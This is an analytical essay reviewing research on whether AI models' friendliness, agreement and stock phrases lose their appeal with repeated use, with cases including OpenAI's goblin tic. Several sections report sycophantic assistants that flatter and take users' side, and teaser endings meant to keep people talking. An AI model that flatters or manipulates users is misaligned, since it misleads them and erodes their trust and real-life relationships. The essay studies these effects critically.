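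Participants also did weekly tasks designed to measure influence, in which they discussed moral dilemmas, whether to give part of a £5 bonus to charity, and whether to stay in the study. The researchers are publishing those results separately. If the tasks made some people suspicious of a friendly assistant's motives, that suspicion could have affected their daily ratings, and the effect would appear in the published slopes as a loss of charm.

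Participants could not turn the friendliness down, because the researchers had chosen a vector whose effect persisted even when people asked for a different style. This made the comparison cleaner, but it also kept irritated participants talking to the version that irritated them. Users of commercial assistants can often choose a more professional tone in the settings or ask for fewer jokes. Some would do so in the second week, and the assistant's personality would then stop wearing on them.

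## Studies in which an assistant's appeal holds or grows

Kirk and colleagues' trial suggests that people can tire of a friendly assistant within a month, but it doesn't establish that every trait loses its appeal. In several other trials, ratings held steady or rose as people kept using an assistant. However, most of these trials measured something other than liking, and none lasted longer than about four weeks.

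### Three weeks of agreement

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, tested how people respond to an assistant that keeps taking their side. They randomly gave 1,364 American adults a sycophantic assistant, a neutral one, a challenging one or none. People with an assistant had 12 conversations of at least seven turns each over three weeks. They picked from 16 topics, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep, in which the user was considering, or had already done, something that might be unwise. The researchers chose topics where uncritical agreement could do real harm.

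All three assistants ran on GPT-4o with the same instructions about tone and style. One was told to affirm the user's views, another questioned them, and the third was neutral. Language models tend to agree with people even without being told to, so the researchers had the model review each of the neutral assistant's draft replies and remove any praise or agreement. This design isolates a single trait better than Kirk and colleagues' steering vector, which combined jokes, displays of emotion and claims of personal experience.

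People rated each conversation afterward, and the only rating that rose over the three weeks was how well they felt the AI understood them. It rose slightly for both the neutral and the sycophantic assistants, but the sycophantic one started higher and gained faster. Other ratings, such as how good people felt and how certain they were of their own view, stayed flat or fell slightly. The sycophantic assistant still scored higher than the other two for helpfulness. None of the assistants remembered earlier conversations, so the rise in feeling understood did not come from the AI learning more about people.

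On this one measure, the advantage of an assistant that agreed with people over a neutral one grew with exposure. But the ratings did not cover how likeable or engaging the assistant was, so some people may have grown bored with the agreement while still feeling understood.

A lasting appeal isn't necessarily good for the user. People with the sycophantic assistant were less satisfied with their real-life social contact than people with the neutral one (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale), although they spent as much time with others. Ibrahim and colleagues think this is because users compared other people with the AI. Those with the neutral assistant rated other people 0.56 points higher than the AI at understanding them, but those with the sycophantic assistant rated other people only 0.13 points higher. The AI might also have turned users against the friends and relatives they were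 discussing. An extra study of 1,099 people found no increase in blame after a single conversation, but repeated conversations might have a different effect.

In a separate study, 500 people exchanged three turns with each of the three assistants, without labels and in random order, and then picked the one they most wanted to keep talking to. The sycophantic assistant was picked by 54.6% of them, compared with the third expected by chance. Those who picked it tended to say that it understood them best, but they were no more likely than others to say it gave the most useful advice.

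Three turns are enough to estimate the first-meeting effect, *a*, but not the slope. After 12 conversations, participants in the three-week trial could have said whether they would still choose the same assistant, but they had no chance to compare all three.

### Five days of relationship advice

Akbulut and colleagues found a broader rise. In one group the chatbot had no information about the user, in another it had summaries of their earlier conversations, and in the third it had a summary of a long questionnaire the user had filled in beforehand. Ratings of closeness rose by 0.15 points a session, and ratings of competence and usefulness by 0.14 each, so each rating gained more than half a point by the fifth day. The ratings rose at about the same pace in all three groups.

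After the first session, people in both personalised groups were less inclined to follow the chatbot's advice than people in the group without personalisation, but by the fifth day the gap had narrowed considerably, perhaps because people had got used to the personalisation. The researchers suggest that a chatbot that seems to know someone it has just met may come across as presumptuous. But the group with conversation summaries showed the same early reluctance, even though there were no earlier conversations to summarise on the first day. Both groups' chatbots had instructions on how to personalise replies, and the wording of those instructions may have put people off.

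Dropouts can't explain the rise in closeness. The researchers analysed only people who finished, and just under 10% had dropped out. The dropouts' ratings would have had to fall by more than five points for the overall average to stay flat, but the average rating was only about 4.2.

It is less clear whether the chatbot's character contributed to the rise, because no group used a chatbot with a different manner. In a two-day pilot, the chatbot sometimes escalated the emotion in a conversation, so the researchers rewrote its instructions to prevent this. Participants in the main study therefore never used the version most likely to grate. The subject also changed daily, from setting boundaries to repairing strained relationships, which kept the conversations fresh. If everyone took the subjects in the same order, the rise may have occurred because the later ones suited the chatbot better.

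### Two to four weeks with other assistants

The fourteen-day trial of the companion agent PAIR involved far more frequent contact. In *PAIR*, Quan, Ding and colleagues (2026) report that 19 of 24 recruits finished, after an average of 57.5 sessions each. Most sessions lasted less than three minutes. Helpfulness ratings rose, as described earlier, but ratings of PAIR's warmth and of how well it understood people showed no reliable trend.

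In the interviews, however, six of the 19 said that PAIR drew on a fixed pool of suggestions. One, P16, began with detailed accounts of her day but shared less after getting repetitive advice, though she stayed in the study. *From Momentary Emotion Inference to Sustained Emotion Support* reports that another, P8, also noticed "almost identical" replies but came to accept them. A third could not tell whether PAIR had improved or she had become better at talking to it. Quan and colleagues could not determine which was true because the trial had no comparison group.

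Researchers have also given a plain chatbot, built on GPT-4.1, to 110 people who already used the companion apps Replika or Character.AI. Participants talked to it once a week for four weeks and rated it on the same scales as their own companion. In the first week they found it 0.28 points less engaging than their companion, on a seven-point scale. The gap widened to 0.70 in the second week, then shrank to 0.58 in the third and 0.28 in the fourth. People may at first have judged the new bot by habits formed with the old one, been disappointed, and then warmed to it. Responses to the rabbit-shaped robots in Dutch homes followed a similar course. As in that study, attrition may have helped narrow the gap, because only 84 people were left by the fourth week.

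In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen, but shifts preferences*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) report a further result from the four-week trial that OpenAI ran with the MIT Media Lab. Before and after the trial, participants said whether they would choose to talk to an AI about personal issues and whether they would choose a human, and they could say yes to both. The share choosing AI rose from 25.4% to 31.9%, while the share choosing a human fell from 82.1% to 76.5%.

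The change depended on what people discussed with ChatGPT, not just on using it every day. Among those told to discuss personal matters, the share choosing AI rose from 31.6% to 43.2%. It rose from 24.9% to 34.4% among those who could discuss anything, and barely changed among those with impersonal topics, from 20.2% to 19.0%.

Attrition is a bigger problem here than in the other trials. The analysis includes only 981 of the 1,911 people who completed the first survey. A fall of about seven percentage points among the missing 930 would cancel the overall rise. The starting figures are also suspicious, because random assignment should have given the three groups similar preferences, yet 31.6% of the personal group already favoured AI, compared with 20.2% of the impersonal group. People who disliked confiding in a machine may have dropped out more often when they had to do it every day. Shi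 and colleagues adjusted for starting preferences, but no adjustment can recover the dropouts' final preferences.

They measured something closer to wanting than to liking. Kirk and colleagues also saw signs of wanting rise over four weeks, while their participants found the friendly assistants less engaging, so the two results are consistent.

### The return of GPT-4o

No trial has lasted as long as some people's use of GPT-4o. The model had been part of ChatGPT since May 2024, and when OpenAI withdrew it in August 2025, users protested until the company restored it for paying customers. Some of those users would have experienced its warmth for more than a year by then, and they still wanted it back.

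The same model had drawn complaints about flattery in April. Those complaints are compatible with the August protests because OpenAI had rolled back the April update within days, and the protesters wanted the milder version. People in Kirk and colleagues' trial also preferred moderate friendliness to the strongest level. The complaints and the protests probably also came largely from different people.

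The protests show that some long-term users valued GPT-4o, but not how many, since even a tiny share of ChatGPT's users could fill a forum. Users who had tired of GPT-4o had no reason to join in. Some protesters may have missed a tool whose habits they had learned to work with, and others may have objected to losing it without warning.

A protest is also more direct evidence that users want an assistant than that they like it. Kirk and colleagues cite reports of people distressed when an outage or a service change cut them off from an AI companion. A few users may have lost much more than a pleasant tone. *Chatbot lovers foreshadow AI's new normal* (Jones, 2026) describes a man who spent a Valentine's date in his backyard with Sol, his ChatGPT companion, photographing the moon through a telescope.

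### The same manner, different users

Average liking can stay level while some people grow fonder of an assistant and others tire of it. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, 59% of participants came to like their assistant more over the month and 41% less. P8 and P16 encountered the same repetition during the same two weeks, but it bothered only one of them.

Whether people wanted to talk to an AI may explain part of the difference. In two experiments, Shi and colleagues asked people whether they would rather share a recent emotional experience with an AI or with a human stranger. About two-thirds chose the AI. The researchers then assigned each person a partner at random for a five-minute text chat, regardless of their answer. People who had chosen the AI and got it enjoyed the conversation more than people who talked to a human. Those who had chosen a human but got the AI did not enjoy it reliably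 more, although they were somewhat more satisfied.

A language model scored the AI's replies for empathy, and the scores did not differ between people who had asked for an AI and people who hadn't. The experiment gave the same results with GPT-4o and with Claude Opus 4.6.

This could matter for whether a personality wears thin, although each person had only one conversation. Trials assign people a conversational style at random, so they include many who would never have picked it. Outside a trial, someone who dislikes a chatty assistant can switch to another, and those who stay are more likely to like the chattiness. A trait may therefore keep its appeal better among an assistant's actual users than in a trial, even if it wears thin for the average person.

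Personality is a less certain guide to who gets tired of praise. Ibrahim and colleagues found no sign that the sycophantic assistant had stronger effects on people who were more agreeable, had weaker social ties or already trusted AI advice. But they looked at effects on people's relationships and choice of adviser, so the result doesn't settle the question. Some people recognise flattery and enjoy it anyway, as one user told Caddy (2026) in *I find it sycophantic, but it gives me dopamine hits*. Caddy, a technology journalist, dislikes the flattery.

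### Why the results conflict

The trials differ in so many ways that setting them side by side is useful.

| Trial | Length | What varied between groups | Rose | Flat or fell | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kirk and colleagues | 20 sessions, 4 weeks | Friendliness, topic, memory | Sadness at parting | Engagingness of warm versions; feeling understood | 11% |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | 12 sessions, 3 weeks | Agreement | Feeling understood | Other session ratings | 16% |
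| Akbulut and colleagues | 5 sessions, 5 days | Knowledge of the user | Closeness, competence, usefulness | Appropriateness | 10% |
| Quan and colleagues | About 57 short sessions, 2 weeks | Nothing | Helpfulness | Warmth; feeling understood | 21% |
| Shi and colleagues | Daily, 4 weeks | Topic, text or voice | Choosing AI for personal issues | The same choice after impersonal topics | 49% |

Different measures explain much of the conflict between these studies, since people seem to tire of an assistant's company sooner than its help. Only Kirk and colleagues repeatedly asked how engaging and likeable the assistant was, and only they found that a trait's appeal declined. The others mostly asked whether it was useful, competent or understanding, or whether people would choose it again. Kirk and colleagues' own data support this explanation, since their friendly assistants lost ground on engagingness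 but not on helpfulness.

The warm versions lost 0.17 points a session, which over 12 sessions comes to about 1.9 points out of 100, or 0.1 on a seven-point scale. Ibrahim and colleagues describe most of their ratings as flat or slightly lower, and those ratings could include a decline of this size.

The results on feeling understood are harder to reconcile, because the feeling rose in one trial, fell in another and stayed level in a third. In Kirk and colleagues' trial it fell by 1.7 points out of 100 each week, and faster with the friendlier assistants. Ibrahim and colleagues asked about it after each conversation, when a sympathetic reply was still fresh, whereas Kirk and colleagues asked once a week, as part of a broader measure that included feeling connected to the AI. Someone could feel well understood after a conversation and still doubt, days later, that they had much of a connection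 with the AI. The difference in wording might account for the whole disagreement, but nobody has put both sets of questions to the same people.

The traits also differed in how much they depended on the user. Agreement responds to what the user has just said, so it changes each time. An assistant that backed Ruth's decision to drop a supplier one day and her new opening hours the next would be telling her two different things. Jokes and invented memories depend less on what she says, and may start to sound alike. This fits the research on human conversation, which finds that people like partners who respond to them. But people with the neutral assistant also felt better understood over time, so agreement can explain only why the sycophantic one gained faster.

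Differences in memory can't be the main reason why ratings rose in some trials and fell in others. Two trials randomly gave some people an assistant with memory, and in both, ratings followed much the same trend with memory as without it. People also felt increasingly understood by Ibrahim and colleagues' assistants, which had no memory.

Personal topics don't explain the difference either. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, personal conversations lost their appeal faster than policy debates, and their helpfulness fell by 0.28 points a session relative to the debates. But in the two trials devoted entirely to personal problems, usefulness rose in one and helpfulness did not fall by much in the other. Variety within the topic may still matter. Ibrahim and colleagues offered 16 subjects for 12 conversations, so nobody had to discuss the same one twice.

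Duration could still help explain why the results differ. Five sessions might cover only the rising part of Berlyne's curve, while 20 could reach the decline. However, usefulness ratings in the five-day trial rose by over half a point on a scale with only a few points, whereas Kirk and colleagues' slope implies a loss of less than one point out of 100 over five sessions. A difference that large probably has other causes as well. Counting sessions also exaggerates the gap in exposure, because Akbulut and colleagues' conversations lasted 15 to 20 minutes and Kirk and colleagues' only 5 to 10. The five-day participants may have talked to their chatbot for 100 minutes in total, as long as some people in the month-long trial.

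The model may also matter, since Kirk and colleagues used a Llama model and Ibrahim and colleagues used GPT-4o. But no trial has tested one trait on two models over several weeks, so the model's effect can't be separated from the trait's. Attrition is a serious concern for Shi and colleagues' result and a moderate one for PAIR's. In Akbulut and colleagues' study, attrition was too small to reverse the result.

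### How long the studies last

The longest study of chatbot use, *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (2026), followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for 12 months. According to Hedrih (2026), in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*, lonely people turned to chatbots for company and may have become lonelier as a result. This helps judge whether a lasting bond is good for people, but the study was about loneliness, and people can feel lonelier while liking a chatbot's jokes as much as ever. The year-long survey of Character.AI users was also about well-being, and the six-month study of Bing Copilot was about what people used it for.

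Studies that give people a particular assistant are much shorter. *From Momentary Emotion Inference to Sustained Emotion Support* compares PAIR with several other emotional support systems built on language models. Three of those were tested for 28 days. The longest trial, of the mental health chatbot Therabot, lasted eight weeks, with four weeks of daily use and then four weeks of optional use. The paper also cites a review of 32 randomised trials of AI emotional support, most of which reported no follow-up beyond eight weeks. In *Longitudinal Study on Social and Emotional Use of AI Conversational Agent*, Chandra, Hernandez and colleagues followed people for five weeks.

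None of these studies spent several months tracking how much people liked a particular trait. Kirk and colleagues' trial is still the closest, but it ended after 20 conversations. If Ruth opens her bakery six days a week, she hears her twentieth compliment early in the fourth week, more than two months before her story ends.

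## How a charming phrase becomes irritating

The assistant opens every reply to Ruth with a compliment, so she can hardly miss it. Most of an assistant's habits appear less often, so a user may enjoy a phrase several times before she realises it is a habit. A tester may never realise it, because testers read too few replies.

### Two per cent of six hundred

Suppose an assistant uses the phrase "here's the fun part" in 2% of its replies. A tester who reads five replies has a 9.6% chance of seeing it, since 1 − 0.98⁵ ≈ 0.096. A user who reads 600 replies a month sees it about 12 times a month. The table repeats these calculations for other hypothetical rates.

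| Share of replies with the phrase | Chance a five-reply tester sees it | Chance the tester sees it twice or more | Times a user sees it in 600 replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 2.5% | 0.02% | 3 |
| 2% | 9.6% | 0.4% | 12 |
| 10% | 41% | 8% | 60 |
| 50% | 97% | 81% | 300 |

Hiring more testers doesn't help much. If 1,000 people read five replies each, the 2% phrase will turn up about 100 times, but only about four testers will see it more than once and be able to notice that it repeats.

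Heavy users should also tire of a phrase sooner. On the invented curve given earlier for Ruth's compliment, liking peaked at the ninth exposure and returned to its starting level by the thirtieth. Someone who reads 600 replies a month would see the phrase that appears in 2% of replies for the ninth time after about three weeks, and for the thirtieth after about two and a half months. Ruth, who asks one question a morning, would need about fifteen months to see it nine times.

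An assistant has many such habits, though. If it had twenty stock phrases and each appeared independently in 2% of replies, about a third of all replies would contain at least one. In practice, phrases cluster by subject. Someone who asks for consolation during a divorce may see the consoling phrases every evening, while a programmer rarely sees them.

A verbal tic is a phrase or formula that a model uses far more often than the content requires. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) warn in *Verbal tics in frontier language models* that a raw count can't identify a tic. Technical terms have to recur, and reassurance may suit a person who has just disclosed something painful. "Preheat the oven" could appear in most of an assistant's recipes without being a tic. A researcher therefore needs to compare the assistant's writing with other writing that serves the same purpose.

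### Why models repeat themselves

Early versions of ChatGPT had very few jokes. *ChatGPT is fun, but it is not funny!* (2023) asked it for a joke a thousand times and got 1,008, of which 917 were versions of the same 25. Even if those 25 had been equally common, someone who asked for a joke every day would probably have heard a repeat within a week or so.

Newer models still reuse the same material. In the joke-writing test in *Persona Generators* (2026), ordinary prompts kept producing jokes about skeletons, atoms and a snail that walks into a car dealership. *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?* (2026) is named after Elias, a lighthouse keeper who keeps appearing in models' fiction.

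The largest count of repeated phrases comes from poetry. *Language Models are Lazy Poets* (Matthews and Hamilton, 2026) covers 1.1 million poems from 16 downloadable models. The poems came from about 70,000 different prompts across 15 poetic forms and 248 subjects, so repeated prompts can't explain the repetition. Every model used the word "light" in more than 40% of its poems. Mistral's Ministral models opened 16.8% of theirs with "in twilight's hush". Someone who asked one of these models for a poem every week would get that opening about nine times a year, whatever the poems were about.

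Published human poets repeat themselves less than the models do. The most common 1% of content words accounted for 25% of word occurrences in a collection of 1,442 human poems, against 46% to 62% for the models. The comparison is rough, because the human collection is far smaller than the models' and contains only work that editors chose to publish. The models could also use many more words and rhymes than they usually did.

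One cause is the human ratings that guide training. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Verbalized Sampling* that raters prefer text that is familiar and easy to take in, for some of the same reasons that people come to like a face they have seen before. They compared 6,874 pairs of replies from a dataset in which people had scored correctness and helpfulness. The replies in each pair answered the same prompt and were equally correct, but raters tended to find the more typical reply more helpful. A reply is more typical if a base model, which has learned from large amounts of text but not from ratings, gives it a higher probability.

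In Zhang and colleagues' model of this bias, the reward for a reply is its true quality plus α × log(*p*), where *p* is the base model's probability for the reply and α is the strength of the raters' taste for the typical. Put that into the textbook version of training described earlier, with *k* as the weight of the penalty for drifting from the original model, and the trained model's probability for a reply is proportional to

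*p*^(1 + α/*k*) × exp(quality/*k*)

When several replies are equally good, only the first factor matters, and it favours whichever reply was already the most common. Suppose a base model would tell three equally good jokes 50%, 30% and 20% of the time. With an exponent of 3, the shares become 78%, 17% and 5%. The researchers estimated α at 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another. With an α of 0.57 and the *k* of 0.1 used earlier, the exponent is 6.7 and the most common joke gets 97%. Real training measures rewards on other scales, so the 97% is only an illustration, but any positive α increases the most common joke's share.

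Raters may therefore cause the repetition without being wrong about any single reply.

Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, blame the algorithm instead. They argue that the penalty for drifting makes the model overrepresent majority opinions, and would do so even if raters had no preference for typical responses. In the earlier example, this effect turned a 64% preference for compliments into compliments in 99% of replies. Both explanations can be true, since the algorithm can also exaggerate a bias in the raters' votes.

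Neither explanation covers every case. *Elias* traced the lighthouse keeper to documents in the training data, so some stock phrases probably come from there too. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) found that training on example texts can make a model's output less or more varied than the examples, depending on the model and the data. The paper does accept that training on preferences has been shown to reduce variety.

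Developers can easily miss the loss. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) points out that grading outputs one at a time won't reveal it, because each repeated output is good on its own.

### Would another assistant be any different?

A user who is sick of one assistant's phrases might switch to a competitor. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Artificial Hivemind* that she would find much the same ideas there. They gave 25 models 100 open-ended requests, 50 times each, and used software to score how similar the replies were in meaning, on a scale where unrelated texts score near 0 and identical texts score 1. For 79% of the combinations of model and request, the model's own replies had an average similarity above 0.8. Replies from different models averaged between 0.71 and 0.82. When asked for a metaphor about time, most models compared it to a river.

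Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that the scores look high mainly because the study compared them with scores for replies to unrelated requests. Two replies to the same request will share a subject and much of their vocabulary even when they express different ideas. They measured pairs of this kind, such as one reply that calls time a river and another that calls it a thief, and found a typical similarity of 0.70 to 0.72. Between 20% and 32% of these pairs scored above 0.8. The original study's pairs did so two to three times as often, so some excess similarity remains, but much less than first appeared.

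Nobody has collected a matching set of human replies. People have compared time to a river since antiquity, and a group of strangers might do so nearly as often as the models. In the current version of their paper, Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison with unrelated requests is not a matched baseline.

When an assistant's manner annoys someone, the wording probably matters more than the idea, and wording varies considerably between models. Matthews and Hamilton found the word "plea" in 26% to 53% of poems by Google's Gemma models, depending on the model's size, and in no more than 2% of poems by other models. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) likewise describes a distinct fingerprint for each model, such as Gemma's frequent use of the name Elara for characters. Switching assistants should therefore bring relief until the user has heard the new one's tics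 too many times as well.

### The goblins

The best-documented tic is ChatGPT's habit of mentioning goblins, even in explanations of software bugs. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the habit to a reward signal for one optional personality. Raters' taste for the familiar can't explain it, because goblins are not typical of such explanations.

After OpenAI released GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, and the company began to check it for verbal tics. A safety researcher had come across "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times and asked colleagues to include them in the check. Since the launch, ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175% and its use of "gremlin" by 52%. This didn't look especially alarming at the time, and a single "little goblin" in an answer could even be charming.

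With GPT-5.4, in March 2026, users and staff noticed a bigger increase. This time OpenAI looked at which users were getting the goblin mentions. ChatGPT let users choose among several personalities, and one of them, "Nerdy", had instructions to be playful and undercut pretension. Nerdy produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's replies but 66.7% of its goblin mentions, so goblins came up about 78 times as often per reply in Nerdy as in the rest of ChatGPT.

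The instructions explained only part of this, because they didn't mention goblins and the habit had grown from one model to the next. OpenAI's researchers used Codex, the company's coding agent, to compare training outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that didn't. They found that OpenAI had unknowingly rewarded these words, because the reward signal meant to encourage the Nerdy style scored outputs containing them higher in 76.2% of the datasets examined.

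That reward applied only in the model's Nerdy mode, yet goblins spread to its other modes. During training, mentions rose by nearly the same proportion without the Nerdy instructions as with them. OpenAI describes a loop that could make this worse. The reward makes playful replies more likely, some of those replies contain a goblin, and engineers reuse some of the model's replies as examples for further training, which makes the model mention goblins even more. The example data for the next model, GPT-5.5, contained many of them, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. Most mentions of frogs were legitimate, which supports Wu and colleagues' warning about raw counts.

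OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March, removed the reward that favoured creatures and filtered creature words out of the training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, and its mentions of goblins increased again although it never had a Nerdy mode. Employees noticed them as soon as they tried the model in Codex, so OpenAI added an instruction to Codex to suppress them. It also published a command that removes the instruction for users who want the goblins back.

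OpenAI reports how much mentions of the word increased but not how often it appeared before, so the effect on users is hard to judge. Suppose the word appeared once in every 10,000 replies across all of ChatGPT. At the proportions above, Nerdy users would see it once in about 375 replies and everyone else once in about 29,000. Someone reading 600 replies a month would then see the word every two or three weeks in Nerdy mode, or about once in four years outside it. At those invented rates, hardly anyone outside Nerdy could have tired of goblins through their own use. They could still have tired of seeing them in other people's screenshots, and OpenAI's staff see far more of the models' output than any customer does.

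The case is strong evidence of how a tic can grow unnoticed through several releases, but much weaker evidence of how repetition changes whether users like it. OpenAI calls the goblins "delightful or annoying" depending on whom you ask, and reports no ratings from before and after a user had seen a few dozen of them.

### Phrases that a company took out

OpenAI also removed some more ordinary phrases that spring. Its 3 March release note for GPT-5.3 Instant, which promised fewer lines like "Stop. Take a breath.", compares the old and new models' answers to the same questions. When someone asks why they can't find love in San Francisco, the old model first tells them they're not broken. The new model leaves out this opening, which OpenAI calls unnecessary and unhelpful.

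Other habits remained in the same examples. Both models end the San Francisco answer by offering the user a choice of diagnoses and remarking that these are very different problems. The new model ends its answer about a baseball signing with an offer that begins "If you want, I can also explain". Later that month, OpenAI released another update to cut such endings. TechRadar's *'Its most distinguishing characteristic is its humanity' one ChatGPT user says* (2026) quotes the company's promise to reduce "teaser-style phrasing", such as "If you want…" and "You'll never believe…". The article's writer had already published custom instructions to stop these endings, which read like bait to keep people talking, and saw a difference after the update.

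These changes show which phrases annoyed enough people for OpenAI to act. The evidence comes from the company's account of its own product and from users' complaints, and nobody measured whether individual users had liked the phrases at first. "You're not broken" could offend someone on first reading, since the person asked about dating and never suggested being broken. A teaser at the end of an answer may well work several times before the user learns that what follows is rarely worth having. Only the teaser would be an example of wear, but both phrases would lead to the same complaint.

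Wu and colleagues reviewed the evidence on eight developers' current models up to 1 October 2026 and found that some people still complained about stock phrases, while others thought the prose had become clearer. They found few comparable measurements of the newest releases. They also note that Xiaomi replaced MiMo-V2.6-Pro three days after launch with a version meant to repeat itself less, but kept the same name in its programming interface. Anyone comparing a user's irritation from one week to the next would need to account for such a change.

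### Does variety help?

The obvious remedy for repetition is to vary the wording. Timothy Bickmore and colleagues tested this years before language models could do it easily. In one of their early trials, an animated exercise coach called Laura talked to people every day for a month. Her scripts varied a good deal, but most participants found the conversations repetitive at some point, and many lost the motivation to follow her advice. One wished that Laura would change her clothes sometimes. At the start, another had been keen to do whatever Laura asked, because "I thought that every response was a new response."

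That remark suggests how the same words can charm a person at first and irritate them later. Once the person recognises the formula, even the earlier compliments lose some of their value.

In 2010 the team reported an experiment on variety. Twenty-four adults aged 55 to 75 could talk at home every day to a software exercise coach called Karen. For some of them, Karen used the same structure and wording each time, so she always said "Looks like mission accomplished on the exercise" when they met their daily goal. For the others, the software chose at random among five conversation structures, several wordings of every line and five background pictures. After an average of about 100 days, the 18 people who remained switched to the other version for another 126 days. The experiment lasted much longer than any of the month-long trials of language models.

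Participants found the varied Karen less repetitive, talked to her on more days and were more likely to say that they very much wanted to continue. Each person tried both versions, so a difference between the groups can't easily explain this. But the daily question was about wanting to continue, and nobody asked participants how much they liked Karen. Three-quarters of the answers were already the highest possible, which left little room to detect a change.

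Use of both versions fell over time, but ratings of repetitiveness didn't rise reliably, even with the unvarying version. With that version, a strong wish to continue became slightly more common. Some people may have grown used to a fixed routine.

Variety also had a drawback. The program aimed to get people walking, and they walked an estimated 848 more steps a day with the repetitive Karen than with the more varied coach, although their step counts also fell faster with her. The researchers suggest that identical feedback may help to form a habit, or that people took the more entertaining coach less seriously. Ruth might also find variety unhelpful in places. When she checks a flour order half asleep, she can read the answer faster if it always has the same format, and an assistant that rearranged it every morning to seem fresh would be a nuisance. The assistant could vary or drop the compliment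 without changing how it presents the numbers.

In a second experiment, 26 people took part for an average of 29 days. Karen, the cartoon coach, told half of them stories about her own life and told the other half the same stories about a friend. People who heard the first-person stories enjoyed them more and talked to Karen on more days. They didn't find her more dishonest, even though she couldn't have lived the events she described.

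Enjoyment of the stories fell by about 0.035 points a day in both groups, or roughly one point over the month on a five-point scale. This comes close to measuring wear, because the same people rated the same kind of content every day. The researchers think repetition caused the decline, since the software built each day's story from a small set of fragments. The first-person version kept its advantage while enjoyment fell, so people seem to have tired of the stories rather than of the pretence that they were Karen's own. The 11 newcomers also used the system more than the 15 people who had been talking to the coach before the experiment. Sadeghi and colleagues recommend comparing newcomers with existing users as a check for software, though with so few people the two groups could have differed in other ways.

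A language model can produce new wording without a scriptwriter. Zhang and colleagues found that asking a model for five jokes with their probabilities, instead of one joke, made creative writing 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse. Schaeffer and colleagues got more varied metaphors by rewording the request. Their best prompts cut the most common idea's share of classifiable replies from 48% to about 35%, but didn't reliably increase the number of distinct ideas. In both studies, training hadn't removed the model's ability to produce varied writing.

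Telling an assistant to vary its messages may not be enough to keep them from feeling repetitive to someone who uses it every day. *Bloom* (2025) describes Beebo, a health coach that runs on a language model. The prompt for writing its notifications included the last ten it had sent and an instruction to vary them, but some participants still found the notifications repetitive. As Beebo's questions became repetitive too, many people began giving one-word answers, which gave it less to respond to and was likely to make its next question even more generic.

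Shorter messages aren't always a bad sign. Messages also got shorter in the two-week trial of PAIR, but people opened the app just as often. According to *From Momentary Emotion Inference to Sustained Emotion Support*, users had adjusted what they told PAIR as they learned its patterns. A user may send a one-word reply because they have given up or because they have learned that one word is enough, and the developer would have to ask them to find out.

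### The same facts in every answer

An assistant with a memory can also repeat itself by bringing up the same fact about the user in otherwise new answers. Ruth may be pleased that the assistant remembered her bakery the first time it compares a mortgage to a sourdough starter. She may wish it would forget the bakery once it has also used dough to explain a back exercise, a phone contract and a film plot.

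OP-Bench, the test of over-personalisation that Hu and colleagues published in January 2026, was designed to measure this. It has 1,700 items based on long conversation histories from 20 people, and 882 of the items concern repetition. A language model identifies each person's interests, divides each interest into subtopics and writes several open questions on every subtopic. The assistant answers every question and gets the variety score described earlier, which is 1 minus the average similarity between answers. Three answers with pairwise similarities of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 would score 0.3.

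With memory, the score fell further for some other models than for GPT-4o-mini, from 0.63 to as low as 0.40 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 0.67 to as low as 0.38 for the small open model Qwen3-8B. The objection to *Artificial Hivemind* largely does not apply here, because Hu and colleagues compared answers to the same questions with and without memory, and any similarity that comes from the questions themselves is present in both versions.

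The researchers attribute this to memory systems fetching too much and models relying on what they are given. The systems returned stored facts even for unrelated questions. After adjusting for length, the researchers found that models gave these facts more than twice as much weight as the question, judging by the attention scores inside the model. Filtering or compressing the memories helped only partly, and often made the assistant worse at personalising answers when it should.

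The score measures how similar whole answers are, so it is only a rough guide to how often a fact recurs. An assistant could mention Ruth's bakery in ten very different answers and still score well, even though she would have read about it ten times. Counting the mentions of each stored fact would better reflect her experience. It would also show when a fact had to recur, as a nut allergy should in every recipe.

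## When friendliness starts to look like manipulation

A user can tire of compliments without thinking badly of the assistant. But Ruth began to wonder whether the compliments were meant to keep her coming back. Months of use can lead to this suspicion because users learn when the assistant is friendly and when it isn't.

### What a compliment is worth

Suppose Ruth also asks the assistant to look over 200 draft emails to customers, half of them good and half bad. The assistant praises 95 of the good drafts and 90 of the bad ones, so only 51% of the praised drafts are good. Ruth would have put the chance that a draft was good at 50% anyway, so she learns almost nothing from the praise. A choosier assistant might praise 80 of the good drafts and 20 of the bad ones, and its praise would raise her estimate from 50% to 80%.

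How much Ruth learns from praise depends on how many times more likely the assistant is to praise a good draft than a bad one. That ratio is about 1.06 for the generous assistant and 4 for the choosy one. She learns more from the generous assistant when it withholds praise. It does this for 15 of the 200 drafts, and only 5 of those are good, so a lack of praise should lower her estimate of the chance that a draft is good to 33%.

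After one conversation she can't know which kind of assistant she has. Both usually praise good drafts, so the generous assistant is only 1.19 times as likely to praise one (0.95/0.80), but it is 4.5 times as likely to praise a bad draft (0.90/0.20). If she starts out thinking the two kinds are equally likely, two praised bad drafts should make her 95% sure she has the generous one, while ten praised good drafts should make her only 85% sure. People therefore learn most about their assistant from praise they know they haven't earned, like the congratulations Ruth received for half a word.

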